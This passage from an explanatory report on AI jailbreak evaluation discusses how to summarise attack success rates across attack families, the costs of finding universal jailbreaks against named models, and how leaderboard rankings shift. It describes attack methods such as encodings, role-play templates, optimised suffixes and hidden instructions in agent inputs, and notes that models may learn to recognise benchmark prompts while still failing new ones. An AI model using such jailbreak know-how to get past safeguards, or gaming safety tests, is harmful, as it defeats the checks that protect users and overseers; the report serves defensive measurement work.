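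The multilevel model has the same limit as the prediction intervals. Someone who builds an attack against one particular defence is searching for a large value of the interaction term *γ_df*, and we cannot tell from past families how large a value they can find. For an attack made to defeat B, the estimated 2% chance of succeeding more than half the time is therefore likely to be too low, and we cannot estimate by how much from known families, however many we test.

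## Summaries for an attacker who chooses the best attack

Averages, prediction intervals and multilevel models describe an attacker whose choice of family does not depend on how well the family works. But many real attackers can try several families, see which one gets through and keep using it. A buyer who expects such attackers needs different summaries, which show how often the most effective family gets through a defence.

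### The worst family and the worst few

The worst-family rate is the highest success rate that any tested family reaches against a defence. The mean of the worst few families is a softer version. If *r*₍₁₎ is the highest rate, *r*₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, then

worst-family rate = *r*₍₁₎

mean of the worst *k* = (*r*₍₁₎ + … + *r*₍ₖ₎) / *k*

| Summary of the invented table | Defence A | Defence B |
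|---|---|---|
| Worst-family rate | 80% | 35% |
| Mean of the worst two | 62.5% | 30.0% |
| Mean of the worst three | 43.3% | 27.3% |
| Mean of all six | 23.0% | 22.5% |

B is better in every row, by 45 points in the first and half a point in the last. The value of *k* reflects how well the attacker chooses. The first row describes an attacker who always finds the best family, and the last describes one who picks at random.

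Adding near-copies of an attack family barely affects the maximum. With three identical versions of adaptive search, the worst-family rates would still be 80% and 35%, apart from noise. The mean of the worst three families is less robust, because the copies would fill all three places and raise A's figure to 80%.

A missing family can greatly change the maximum. Defence C, the invented defence whose adaptive-search runs crashed, has a worst-family rate of 50% over its five remaining families. That looks much better than A's 80%, although C is worse than A in every family. A report should therefore list the families tested beside any worst-family rate.

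### Union coverage

An attacker can also use different attacks for different goals. Union coverage is the share of harmful goals that at least one of the attacks reaches. If *Sⱼ* is the set of goals on which attack *j* succeeds, then

union coverage = (number of goals in *S₁* ∪ … ∪ *Sₘ*) / (number of goals tested)

The symbol ∪ means that a goal counts once if it is in any of the sets. Suppose a test has five goals, and each of two attacks succeeds on two of them, or 40%:

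| First attack reaches | Second attack reaches | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Goals 1 and 2 | Goals 1 and 2 | 40% |
| Goals 1 and 2 | Goals 2 and 3 | 60% |
| Goals 1 and 2 | Goals 3 and 4 | 80% |

The two success rates are the same in every row, so success rates alone don't determine union coverage. They only limit it to between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, capped at 100%.

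Suppose all six families in the invented table had attacked the same goals. Union coverage would then be between 80% and 100% for A and between 35% and 100% for B. If the families' successes were independent, it would be 90% for A and 79% for B. B's large advantage in worst-family rate could therefore almost disappear against an attacker who tries all six families.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes union coverage alongside its Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the gap between the best and mean success rates as a share of the best. The paper applies both measures across the settings of each of two attacks, using 100 harmful goals and three small open models. The first attack starts from one of three published templates and refines its prompt over one to three rounds. The second encodes the request and has 36 combinations of settings.

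| Attack and model | Mean rate | Best rate | Union coverage | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Refinement, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

According to the paper, the best rate correctly describes the strongest single setting but not everything an attacker can do, because an attacker can switch settings when one fails. The table supports this, since union coverage exceeds the best rate by 18 to 33 points.

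The paper also concludes that the templates complement each other, but the evidence for that is weaker. With three rounds, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of goals against Mistral-7B. If their successes were independent, together they would cover 93% of goals (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), more than the 88% observed. The paper also doesn't test whether running the best template three times would do as well, which it might, since each run is another try.

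The encoding results on Mistral-7B provide better evidence. The six settings with the highest success rates all failed on the same five of the 100 goals, but weaker settings succeeded on each of those five. If the six settings' successes had been independent, all six would have failed on only about 0.1 goals. The five goals were therefore unusually hard for the strong settings but not for the weak ones, unless the judge wrongly counted some of the weaker settings' 30 extra replies to each goal as successes.

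On all three models, the encoding attack's highest rate came from settings that left all 26 letters unchanged and so encoded nothing. For Mistral-7B, the attack's variant sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.19 if we keep only those six settings. Most of the original value therefore comes from including encoded versions that hardly ever worked, perhaps because a small model couldn't read them. Adding poor settings always raises variant sensitivity, but it doesn't change the best rate and cannot lower union coverage.

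### Worst cases in image recognition

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same choice of summaries some years earlier. They studied attacks that alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and found that training a classifier against one kind of alteration often left it open to another. By 2019 and 2020, some were training classifiers against the union of several kinds.

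According to *RoBIC* (2021), the RobustBench leaderboard combines four attacks in one figure. It tries a simple attack on each image and moves to a more complex one only if the first fails, which saves computing time. The share of images that at least one of the four attacks defeats is their union coverage.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defended classifiers under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are harder for everyone to resist, so the researchers compared each classifier's accuracy with what a defence built for that attack can achieve:

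competitiveness ratio = 100 × (accuracy under the attack / best achievable accuracy under the attack)

The denominator of each ratio was estimated by training a reference classifier against that attack. The classifiers were then ranked by their average ratio and, separately, by their lowest ratio. The highest average was 67.76, and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. The three classifiers with the highest worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth by average and were the least accurate on unaltered images. In the worst case, every classifier did worse than random guessing.

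In the invented table, we can treat the better defence's result in each family as the best achievable and use the share of blocked attacks as accuracy. A blocks 20% of adaptive searches and B blocks 65%, which gives A its lowest ratio, 31. B's lowest is 81, for optimised suffixes, where it blocks 78% and A blocks 96%. The average ratios are much closer, at 84 for A and 89 for B. An attack that neither defence could resist would not count against either of them.

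The image results also show how a worst-case score can stop being useful. The top three worst-case scores were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47 out of 100, which gave little help in choosing a classifier. Language models have a similar problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to a defence and used substantial resources could bypass published defences that had originally reported very low attack success rates. Davies reports that the AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, taking between 10 minutes and 7 hours. Those systems would all have the same worst-case success rate, but they can be compared by the time taken to break them.

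### What a success costs the attacker

Security engineers have long described locks and ciphers by the effort it takes to break them. For AI systems, the simplest version is the cost per success. *TRACE* (2026), an evaluation of multi-turn attacks, defines it as

cost per success = average amount spent per goal / attack success rate

and divides the result by the same figure for an undefended model. A ratio of 10 means that the defence has made each success ten times as expensive.

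Cost per success can favour a different defence from the worst-family rate. Suppose that, in the invented table, a plain request costs 1 cent and an adaptive search costs $20 per goal. With plain requests, a success costs $1.00 against A and about 7 cents against B. With adaptive search, it costs $25 against A and $57 against B. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can use plain requests, which makes A about 15 times as expensive to break as B. An attacker who needs one particular answer cannot count on plain requests, which succeed only 1% of the time against A, and will pay more to break B with adaptive search.

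When an attack has not succeeded by the end of a test, testers know only that a first success would take more tries than they made. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, analyses the number of tries before the first success using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. This method uses both successful and unsuccessful runs, so testers do not have to leave out the unsuccessful ones or make up a number of tries for them.

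### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard ranks models by how much it costs to break them reliably (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced human tester chose the other 500. The targets were Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. There were 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

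A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's goals. Running every combination on every goal would have been impractical, so the team screened them in three stages. A combination had to succeed on half of eight goals, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
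|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The headline cost is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the random search found. It was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain.

This figure is a price per jailbreak for someone who buys in bulk, whereas an attacker may need only one. An appendix therefore estimates the cost of the first:

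cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tests each combination on eight goals, then gives the promising ones a full test on 103 goals, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The last factor increases the attacker's work if the successful combinations are mostly variants of one idea, because the attacker then has one idea to find rather than many.

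| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain. Both methods rank the four models in the same order, and the order stayed the same under every change to the settings that Timm and colleagues tried. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5 by the first method, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains by the second. A buyer can rely on the finding that Grok 4.5 is much easier to break than Claude Fable 5, but not on the claim that cyber is its weakest domain.

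The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit on the price, not an estimate of it. If *n* random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*n* of all combinations work. After 1,000 failures, that is 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Doubling the number of failures would double the limit, even if the model stayed the same. The limit depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so it can't show which of the two unbroken models is stronger.

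The judge may also have contributed to the biological result. Compared with human labels, it missed 33% of the successful biological attacks and 11% of the successful cyber attacks. If it missed them at random, an attack that succeeded on every biological goal would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. A cyber attack would reach the bar with a true success rate of 85%. The judge's miss rate must have varied between biological attacks, because the team recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resist biological misuse is weaker than it appears in the table.

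The costs are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but little skill. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones. If each combination costs the same to test, a skilled attacker would spend about a twelfth as much, not counting the value of their time.

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adjust to a system's replies, because they take too many resources to run on this scale. This matters for a defence like A, whose only rate above the 75% bar is for adaptive search. FAR.AI's method would find a universal jailbreak for A only if adaptive attacks were included, and would find none for B either way.

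### Counting computation instead of dollars

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. They ran three attacks on ten open models, with up to ten steps per goal, and recorded how the success rate rose with the average computation. One of their summaries is the computation at which an attack first succeeds on 50% of goals. The table gives it for four of the models, in trillions of operations.

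| Model | Optimised suffixes | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

When an attacker can choose the attack, the lowest number in each row matters most. Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model instead of the smaller one takes 20 times the resources with optimised suffixes but only 2.8 times with templates. An average over the three attacks would exaggerate how much the extra size protects against an attacker who uses templates.

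The last two rows are harder to interpret. Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model more vulnerable to optimised suffixes, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. But templates still took far less effort than suffixes, and the effort they required rose by about 16%. The worst-family success rate after ten steps fell from 98% to 83%. The training therefore helped somewhat against an attacker who chooses by effort or by success rate.

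The full curve of success against computation is more informative than any single point on it, because a cut-off such as 50% doesn't distinguish between attacks that stay below it. On one version of another model, Tulu 3, neither optimised suffixes nor iterative refinement reached 50%, so by this measure both require infinite computation. But refinement succeeded on 42% of goals and gained about seven times as much success per unit of computation as optimised suffixes did.

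Counting operations puts very different attacks on one scale, but it leaves out human work. Templates need few operations partly because other people have already written them. The count also excludes the risk of detection, which may grow with every call to a company's system. An equal limit on calls, like the one He and colleagues used, accounts for that risk better. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attacks designed around a defence and count all harms equally.

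### Luck in the highest rate

The highest of several measured rates tends to be too high, because chance helps to decide which family comes out on top.

Suppose ten families all have a true success rate of 10%, and the testers use 50 prompts for each. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one family has at most *x* successes, the probability that no family has more than *x* is *F*(*x*)^10. *F*(5) is 0.616, so fewer than 1% of such tests would report a worst-family rate of 10% or less. The expected worst-family rate is 16.9%. With fifty families it would be 20.5%, so testing more families makes the same defence look worse. With ten families and 500 prompts each, the expected rate would be about 12%.

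The best correction is to retest the attack family that appeared most effective on fresh prompts and report only the second result. In the example, the second result would be 10% on average. FAR.AI's three stages do part of this, since 40 of the 72 goals in the final stage are new to the combination. A retest gives an unbiased rate for the chosen family, although another family may actually be more effective.

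If a retest is impossible, partial pooling can reduce the bias, as it did for B's adaptive-search rate. The mean of the worst three families is another option, but it is still biased, with an expected value of 14.6% in the example with ten equal families.

A buyer who needs a cautious figure can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for each family and take the highest. That highest limit is a valid upper limit for the worst true rate among the tested families, because it can't be lower than the limit for the family that is truly worst. Using binomial standard errors, the upper limits are about 87% for A and 43% for B. B's upper limit is far below A's measured rate, so luck does not explain the difference.

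### The effort behind a worst case

Incomplete searching, by contrast, makes the worst-family rate too low, because testers who try few attacks or stop early will probably miss the best one. *MT-JailBench* (2026) ran several multi-turn attacks with up to 50 interactions per goal and again with a tighter limit. Attacks that restart or backtrack after a failure lost much of their success under the tighter limit. *MT-JailBench* concludes that their success rate partly measures how much searching the testers allowed.

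Testing more prompts per family reduces the first bias but not the second, and the two may not cancel out. A developer who tests three families and reports a worst-family rate of 20% may have a weaker defence than one who tests thirty and reports 40%. The two rates are comparable only if both developers used the same families and budgets, or if an independent tester attacked both defences with equal effort.

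A developer judged on a worst-family rate has an incentive to test less, while one judged on an average can improve its score by adding attack families that its model easily resists. Having an outside body choose the attacks removes both incentives. A developer that runs its own tests can at least publish the number of attacks, the budget and the time that skilled people spent looking for a weakness.

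### When an average is the right choice

A worst-family rate gives full weight to one family, however rare or laborious it is, so an attack that needs a week of expert work would count as much as one that anybody can copy from a forum. The rate also doesn't account for harm. A family that succeeds 80% of the time but yields only rude jokes would set it, even if another succeeds 20% of the time and yields usable instructions for a weapon. Reporting the worst family separately for each of the severity grades that Ferreira describes could help.

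Dai and colleagues point out that expected error is a suitable measure when the defender knows how often attackers will use each attack. These frequencies must also stay much the same once the defence is in place. This is plausible for users who make harmful requests casually and give up after a refusal, but not for a group determined to get one particular answer.

The best summary also depends on how much harm each success can do. If one success could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, a low average success rate is not reassuring when a known method works 80% of the time. If each success does a small and similar amount of harm, the total number of successes matters more, and a weighted average predicts it.

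For example, suppose a company's chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. The two hard families each account for 2.5% of them, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. The company should expect about 620 harmful replies a month with defence A and 1,930 with B. If those replies are about equally harmful, it should choose A, even though A's worst-family rate is more than twice B's.

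## Why leaderboard rankings change

The order on a leaderboard can reverse even when no system has changed. A change in the averaging rule, the judge, the attack budget, the competing systems or the attack families can cause such a rank reversal. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, deals with the same problem, since voters rank candidates differently and a rule has to combine their rankings into one order. We can apply it here by treating each attack family as a voter and each system as a candidate.

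### Average scores and win rates

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only the order of the systems on each task. The usual ordinal rule is the win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of families × number of rivals)

In the invented table, Defence A has a lower attack success rate than Defence B in four of the six families, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. But B has the lower family-weighted average attack success rate, at 22.5% compared with A's 23.0%.

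A win rate counts a one-point lead, which may be noise, as much as a 45-point lead. In an average, by contrast, one family with a large gap can outweigh several others. B's 45-point lead against adaptive search is larger than A's combined 44-point lead on plain requests, role-play and encodings. This problem is serious when tasks use different metrics, but less so for attack success rates, which are all percentages of the same kind.

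HELM, the Stanford project that includes HELM Safety, first ranked models by win rate because its tests had different metrics, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 its capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

### A new competitor can reorder the old ones

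Zhang and Hardt show this dependence with nine tasks and three systems, to which they add a fourth.

| Number of tasks | Order of three systems, best first | Order with System 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three systems, Systems 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and System 3 wins 7. When System 4 is added, System 2 beats it on all nine tasks and System 1 beats it on only six. Systems 1 and 2 are no longer tied, because System 2 now has 19 wins and System 1 has 16. (The paper also counts each system's comparison with itself, so it divides by 36. It prints 17/36 for System 1, but a recount gives 16/36. The order is the same either way.) The results for Systems 1 and 2 on each task have not changed, and System 1 still beats System 2 on six of the nine.

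The same thing can happen to Defences A and B. Suppose B's developer enters two weaker versions of B, each with success rates of 25%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 35% and 50%, in the order of the table. B beats both versions in every family, while A beats them in the first four families and loses to them in the last two. B's wins rise from 2 out of 6 to 14 out of 18, and A's rise from 4 out of 6 to 12 out of 18, so B moves into first place even though neither defence's average has changed.

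### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of problem has no complete cure. Suppose a rule ranks at least three systems using only their order in each of two or more families. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

1. It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of family orders.
2. If one system does better than another in every family, it ranks higher.
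3. No single family always decides the ranking.
4. The order of two systems depends only on how those two compare in each family.

Win rates break the fourth condition. A majority rule, which compares two systems at a time and places the one that does better in more families above the other, meets it but can break the first. In the nine-task example, System 1 beats System 2 on six tasks, System 2 beats System 3 on seven, and System 3 beats System 1 on five. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three.

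The theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the size of the differences between scores. But averaging assumes that a point gained in one attack family can make up for a point lost in another. For rules that use only rank order, the theorem shows that some combinations of rankings cause problems, but not how often those combinations occur in real benchmarks.

### Diversity and sensitivity

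Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the systems. It is one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. With *m* families and *k* systems, let *Rᵢ* be the sum of system *i*'s ranks over the families, and *R̄* the mean of those sums:

*W* = 12 × Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*k*³ − *k*))

diversity = 1 − *W*

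Diversity is 0 if the defences rank in the same order in every family. C, the invented defence, is worse than A everywhere. The order of A, B and C from best to worst is A, C, B in four families and B, A, C in the other two. The rank sums are 8 for A and 14 each for B and C, so *W* is 12 × 24 / (36 × 24) = 0.33 and the diversity is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant alteration can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. They searched for the mixture of such changes that alters the ranking most. For win-rate benchmarks, they kept the top 20% of models and searched for the set of weaker models that would change the ranking most when added.

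Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was the largest move by one model. Across eleven win-rate benchmarks, the corresponding correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The plots also include an artificial benchmark with identical tasks and one with random scores. If the correlations include these two extremes, they will look stronger than they would for the real benchmarks alone.

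| Benchmark | Tasks | Diversity | Pairs reversed, worst case | Largest move, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Six unrelated rankings would have an average diversity of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, so OpenLLM's tasks agreed barely more than they would by chance. This may be partly because Zhang and Hardt used only OpenLLM's top 100 models. Models near the top have similar scores, so small differences between tasks are enough to reorder them.

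The trade-off between attack variety and ranking stability is partly arithmetic. The overall ranking depends on how the attack families are weighted, unless every family ranks the models in the same order. A safety benchmark that covers very different attacks is therefore likely to produce a less stable ranking than one that repeats a single kind of attack, but this is not a reason to prefer the narrower benchmark.

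### Do safety tests disagree as much?

Zhang and Hardt studied older capability benchmarks, which test language understanding, coding and image tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calculates the same coefficient for four safety tests. One gives agents harmful tasks, two hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and the fourth gives the agent targets that are easier to reach by breaking rules. For the 11 models with complete results, *W* was 0.10, which corresponds to a diversity of 0.90.

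Four unrelated rankings would give an average *W* of 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Recalculating *W* from the paper's rounded table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, which doesn't change the conclusion. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on harmful tasks, 0.74, but the best on one of the hidden-instruction tests, 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06 and 1.00 on the same two tests. The other hidden-instruction test barely separated the models, because 10 of the 11 scored zero on it.

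These are four different kinds of risk, so the result may overstate how much attack families disagree within one kind. The hidden-instruction test that did separate the models covers several settings, such as banking and travel. The models ranked in much the same order across the four settings with enough data, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

Other studies also find stable rankings when the technique stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two collections of harmful goals and found rank correlations of at least 0.96 when they held each attack fixed. In *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security comparison of the models behind AI agents, changing how attacks were selected barely affected the overall ranking. Together with the ranking reversals that He and colleagues found between encoding and random-variation attacks, these results suggest that changing the goals or prompts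 affects a ranking much less than changing the technique does.

Results also depend on how many models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably four safety benchmarks together would rank models, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it tested only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data can't show whether a combined ranking would be useless or very good. The paper concludes that the data do not support using a single safety index for deployment decisions.

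### When different orders still fit together

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's first condition is too strict, because a benchmark only needs a rule that works for the combinations of orders that occur, not for every possible combination. They analysed HELM's results for 23 older language models on 57 exam subjects, with metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters instead of tasks.

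Majority cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. Under average rank, a rule equivalent to the win rate, adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. Most subjects therefore contain at least one of these problems, but the counts don't show that the problems are frequent, because each subject offers many groups of models and metrics to search. In a second analysis with many smaller sets of models, the majority rule gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random orders.

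The paper tests for three structures that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. For single-peaked and group-separable orders, the guarantee requires an odd number of voters, which prevents ties. Each percentage is the share of combinations of models and metrics in which the structure held for all 57 subjects.

| Structure | Meaning if the voters are attack families | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only |
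|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | The systems fit on a line such that, in each family, results get worse with distance from the best system | 40.9% | 99.0% |
| Group-separable | Any set of systems splits into two groups, and in each family one whole group beats the other | 34.7% | 88.0% |
| Near-consensus | Any two families disagree about at most one pair of systems | 13.2% | 79.3% |

Nobody appears to have published this test for attack families. Defences may differ mainly in whether they stop fixed prompts or attackers who adapt to replies, in which case they would fit on a line. With only three defences, the orders are single-peaked if at least one defence is never the worst. A is never the worst of A, B and C, so these three pass the test.

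Specialised defences are more likely to fail the test because a perplexity filter, a guard model and a refusal prompt could each be the worst of the three against a different attack family. In that case no line would fit, and a cycle would be possible but not certain.

Even a consistent ranking may not be useful. The majority order of the three invented defences is A, C, B. C ranks above B because it does better against four attack families, although 85% of adaptive searches succeed against C and 35% against B.

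In another example, the published scores from the four agent-safety tests contain no majority cycle among the 11 models with complete scores, although three unrelated orders of 11 models would contain about nine cyclic groups of three on average. But one of the hidden-instruction tests and the rule-breaking test gave nearly opposite orders, so they largely cancelled out. The majority order follows the harmful-task test with only Gemini 3.1 Pro out of place, so it mostly reflects that one test and would mislead a buyer who took it as a summary of all four.

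### Leaving out one family

A simple check on a ranking is to recalculate it without each family in turn. The family-weighted averages of A and B then become:

| Family left out | Defence A | Defence B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.5% | B |
| Plain requests | 27.4% | 24.0% | B |
| Role-play templates | 27.0% | 23.4% | B |
| Encodings | 26.6% | 23.0% | B |
| Optimised suffixes | 26.8% | 22.6% | B |
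| Multi-turn escalation | 18.6% | 22.0% | A |
| Adaptive search | 11.6% | 20.0% | A |

B ranks first only if the benchmark includes both hard families. That choice is open to dispute because, as Maple and colleagues point out, benchmarks select their attacks without a shared scheme for comparing coverage. Comparisons between groups of attacks can change just as easily. In *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, one group of attacks led by 2.3 points but trailed by 1.7 when a single method was excluded.

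Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied a similar check to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and forecasting. For each pair of leading models, Oh tested whether the model with the better mean won on more than 60% of tasks, whether its lead was more than 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, and whether reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks. Between 39% and 75% of pairs failed at least one test, depending on the leaderboard.

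None of these leaderboards concerns safety, but the tests are easy to apply to safety benchmarks. B's lead over A fails all three tests. B wins in 33% of families, its lead is 0.02 standard deviations, and removing one of the six families (17%) reverses the order.

Recalculating the ranking without a given attack family shows whether that family decides the ranking, so the buyer knows which families to think about. It doesn't show that the family should be left out, because a family such as adaptive search may be exactly the attack that the buyer fears.

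### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can also give each system a range of ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build the range from tests between pairs of systems, with a correction for the number of tests. If there are *k* systems, then for each one

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems significantly better

worst possible rank = *k* − number of systems significantly worse

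If one of five systems is significantly better than yours and two are significantly worse, your system's rank is between 2 and 3.

The uncertainty in a model's rank depends on what the analyst treats as a random sample. Neuhof and Benjamini tested 15 language models on 57 exam subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of a model's 570,000 answers as a separate observation, every model had only one plausible rank. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the subjects as the sample, the ranges of plausible ranks overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. When they treated the wordings as the sample, the ranges were narrow again, even with only 57 wordings, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between subjects and not from the smaller sample.

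For attack benchmarks, the same choice is between resampling prompts and resampling families. In the invented table, B would come first on the family-weighted average in about 60% of tests with fresh prompts from the same six families. With a hundred times as many prompts and the same observed rates, that share would be over 99%. If we instead draw six families at random from the original six, allowing repeats and keeping their rates fixed, B comes first in 53% of the draws and A in 46%, and the rest are ties. Adding more prompts to each family would not change these shares.

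A leaderboard that publishes rank ranges should state whether it resampled prompts or attack families, because only resampling families accounts for how ranks could change with a different choice of attacks. The same is true of the standard errors of the averages.

A large test can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, such as two percentage points, that a lead must exceed before it affects the ranking. With that margin, B's half-point lead would not put it ahead of A, however many prompts the testers used.

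### How hard a ranking is to rig

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues compare this to bribing voters, because training on a task moves the model to the top of that task's ranking. They prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under win rates, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty gives little practical protection, because ordinary software found the exact answer for real leaderboards.

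They then calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would need to be trained on to reach first place. The table gives the median across all models.

| Ranking rule | Exam benchmark MMLU, 57 subjects | Reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority rule | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

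The calculation assumes that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. Real training is less effective, so Gordienko and colleagues describe their assumptions as favourable to the developer. A typical model also starts far from the top. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would be enough for 14% of models to reach the top when ranked by mean score, and 5% when ranked by win rate.

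In the invented table, A's developer could take first place on the family-weighted average by cutting the success rate of adaptive search from 80% to 76%. B's developer would have to beat A in two more families to overtake it on win rate, for instance by cutting the success rate of role-play attacks to below 3% and that of encoding attacks to below 5%.

Win rates have this advantage only when developers train on the test. A developer can also rig win rates by entering extra competitors, as B's developer did above with two weak copies, but this doesn't affect averages. To prevent it, an organiser could limit each developer to one entry, or calculate win rates against a fixed set of reference systems.

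For safety, it is also less clear what counts as cheating. Training a model to resist a published attack is a normal way to improve it, but the benchmark score becomes misleading if the model learns to recognise the benchmark's prompts and still fails against new ones from the same family. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as with Fomin's detectors, which did much worse on datasets missing from their training. Testing with prompts the developer has never seen would distinguish real resistance from recognition of the benchmark under any ranking rule.

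### Tiers

If the exact order is unreliable, a leaderboard can sort systems into a few tiers. The evidence suggests that the top and bottom of a ranking are often more stable than the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, combined the prompts from each of five harm benchmarks with the scoring methods of the others and ranked 13 open models under each usable combination. One model always stayed among the three safest, and two models altered to refuse less stayed among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance, in the middle of the table, moved across nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) also found that changing the judge's instructions mainly reversed the order of models in the middle.

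It can be hard to divide systems into tiers. Suppose three systems have attack success rates of 10%, 14% and 18%, and the test can detect only differences of six points or more. The middle system is indistinguishable from both of the others, but those two differ from each other, so any grouping misdescribes at least one pair. Fixed limits avoid this problem. For example, the top tier could require a success rate below 10% in every family. A system's tier then doesn't depend on its competitors, although two nearly equal systems can still fall on opposite sides of a limit.

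Tiers based on the family-weighted average would probably put A and B together and hide how differently they fail.

### Partial orders

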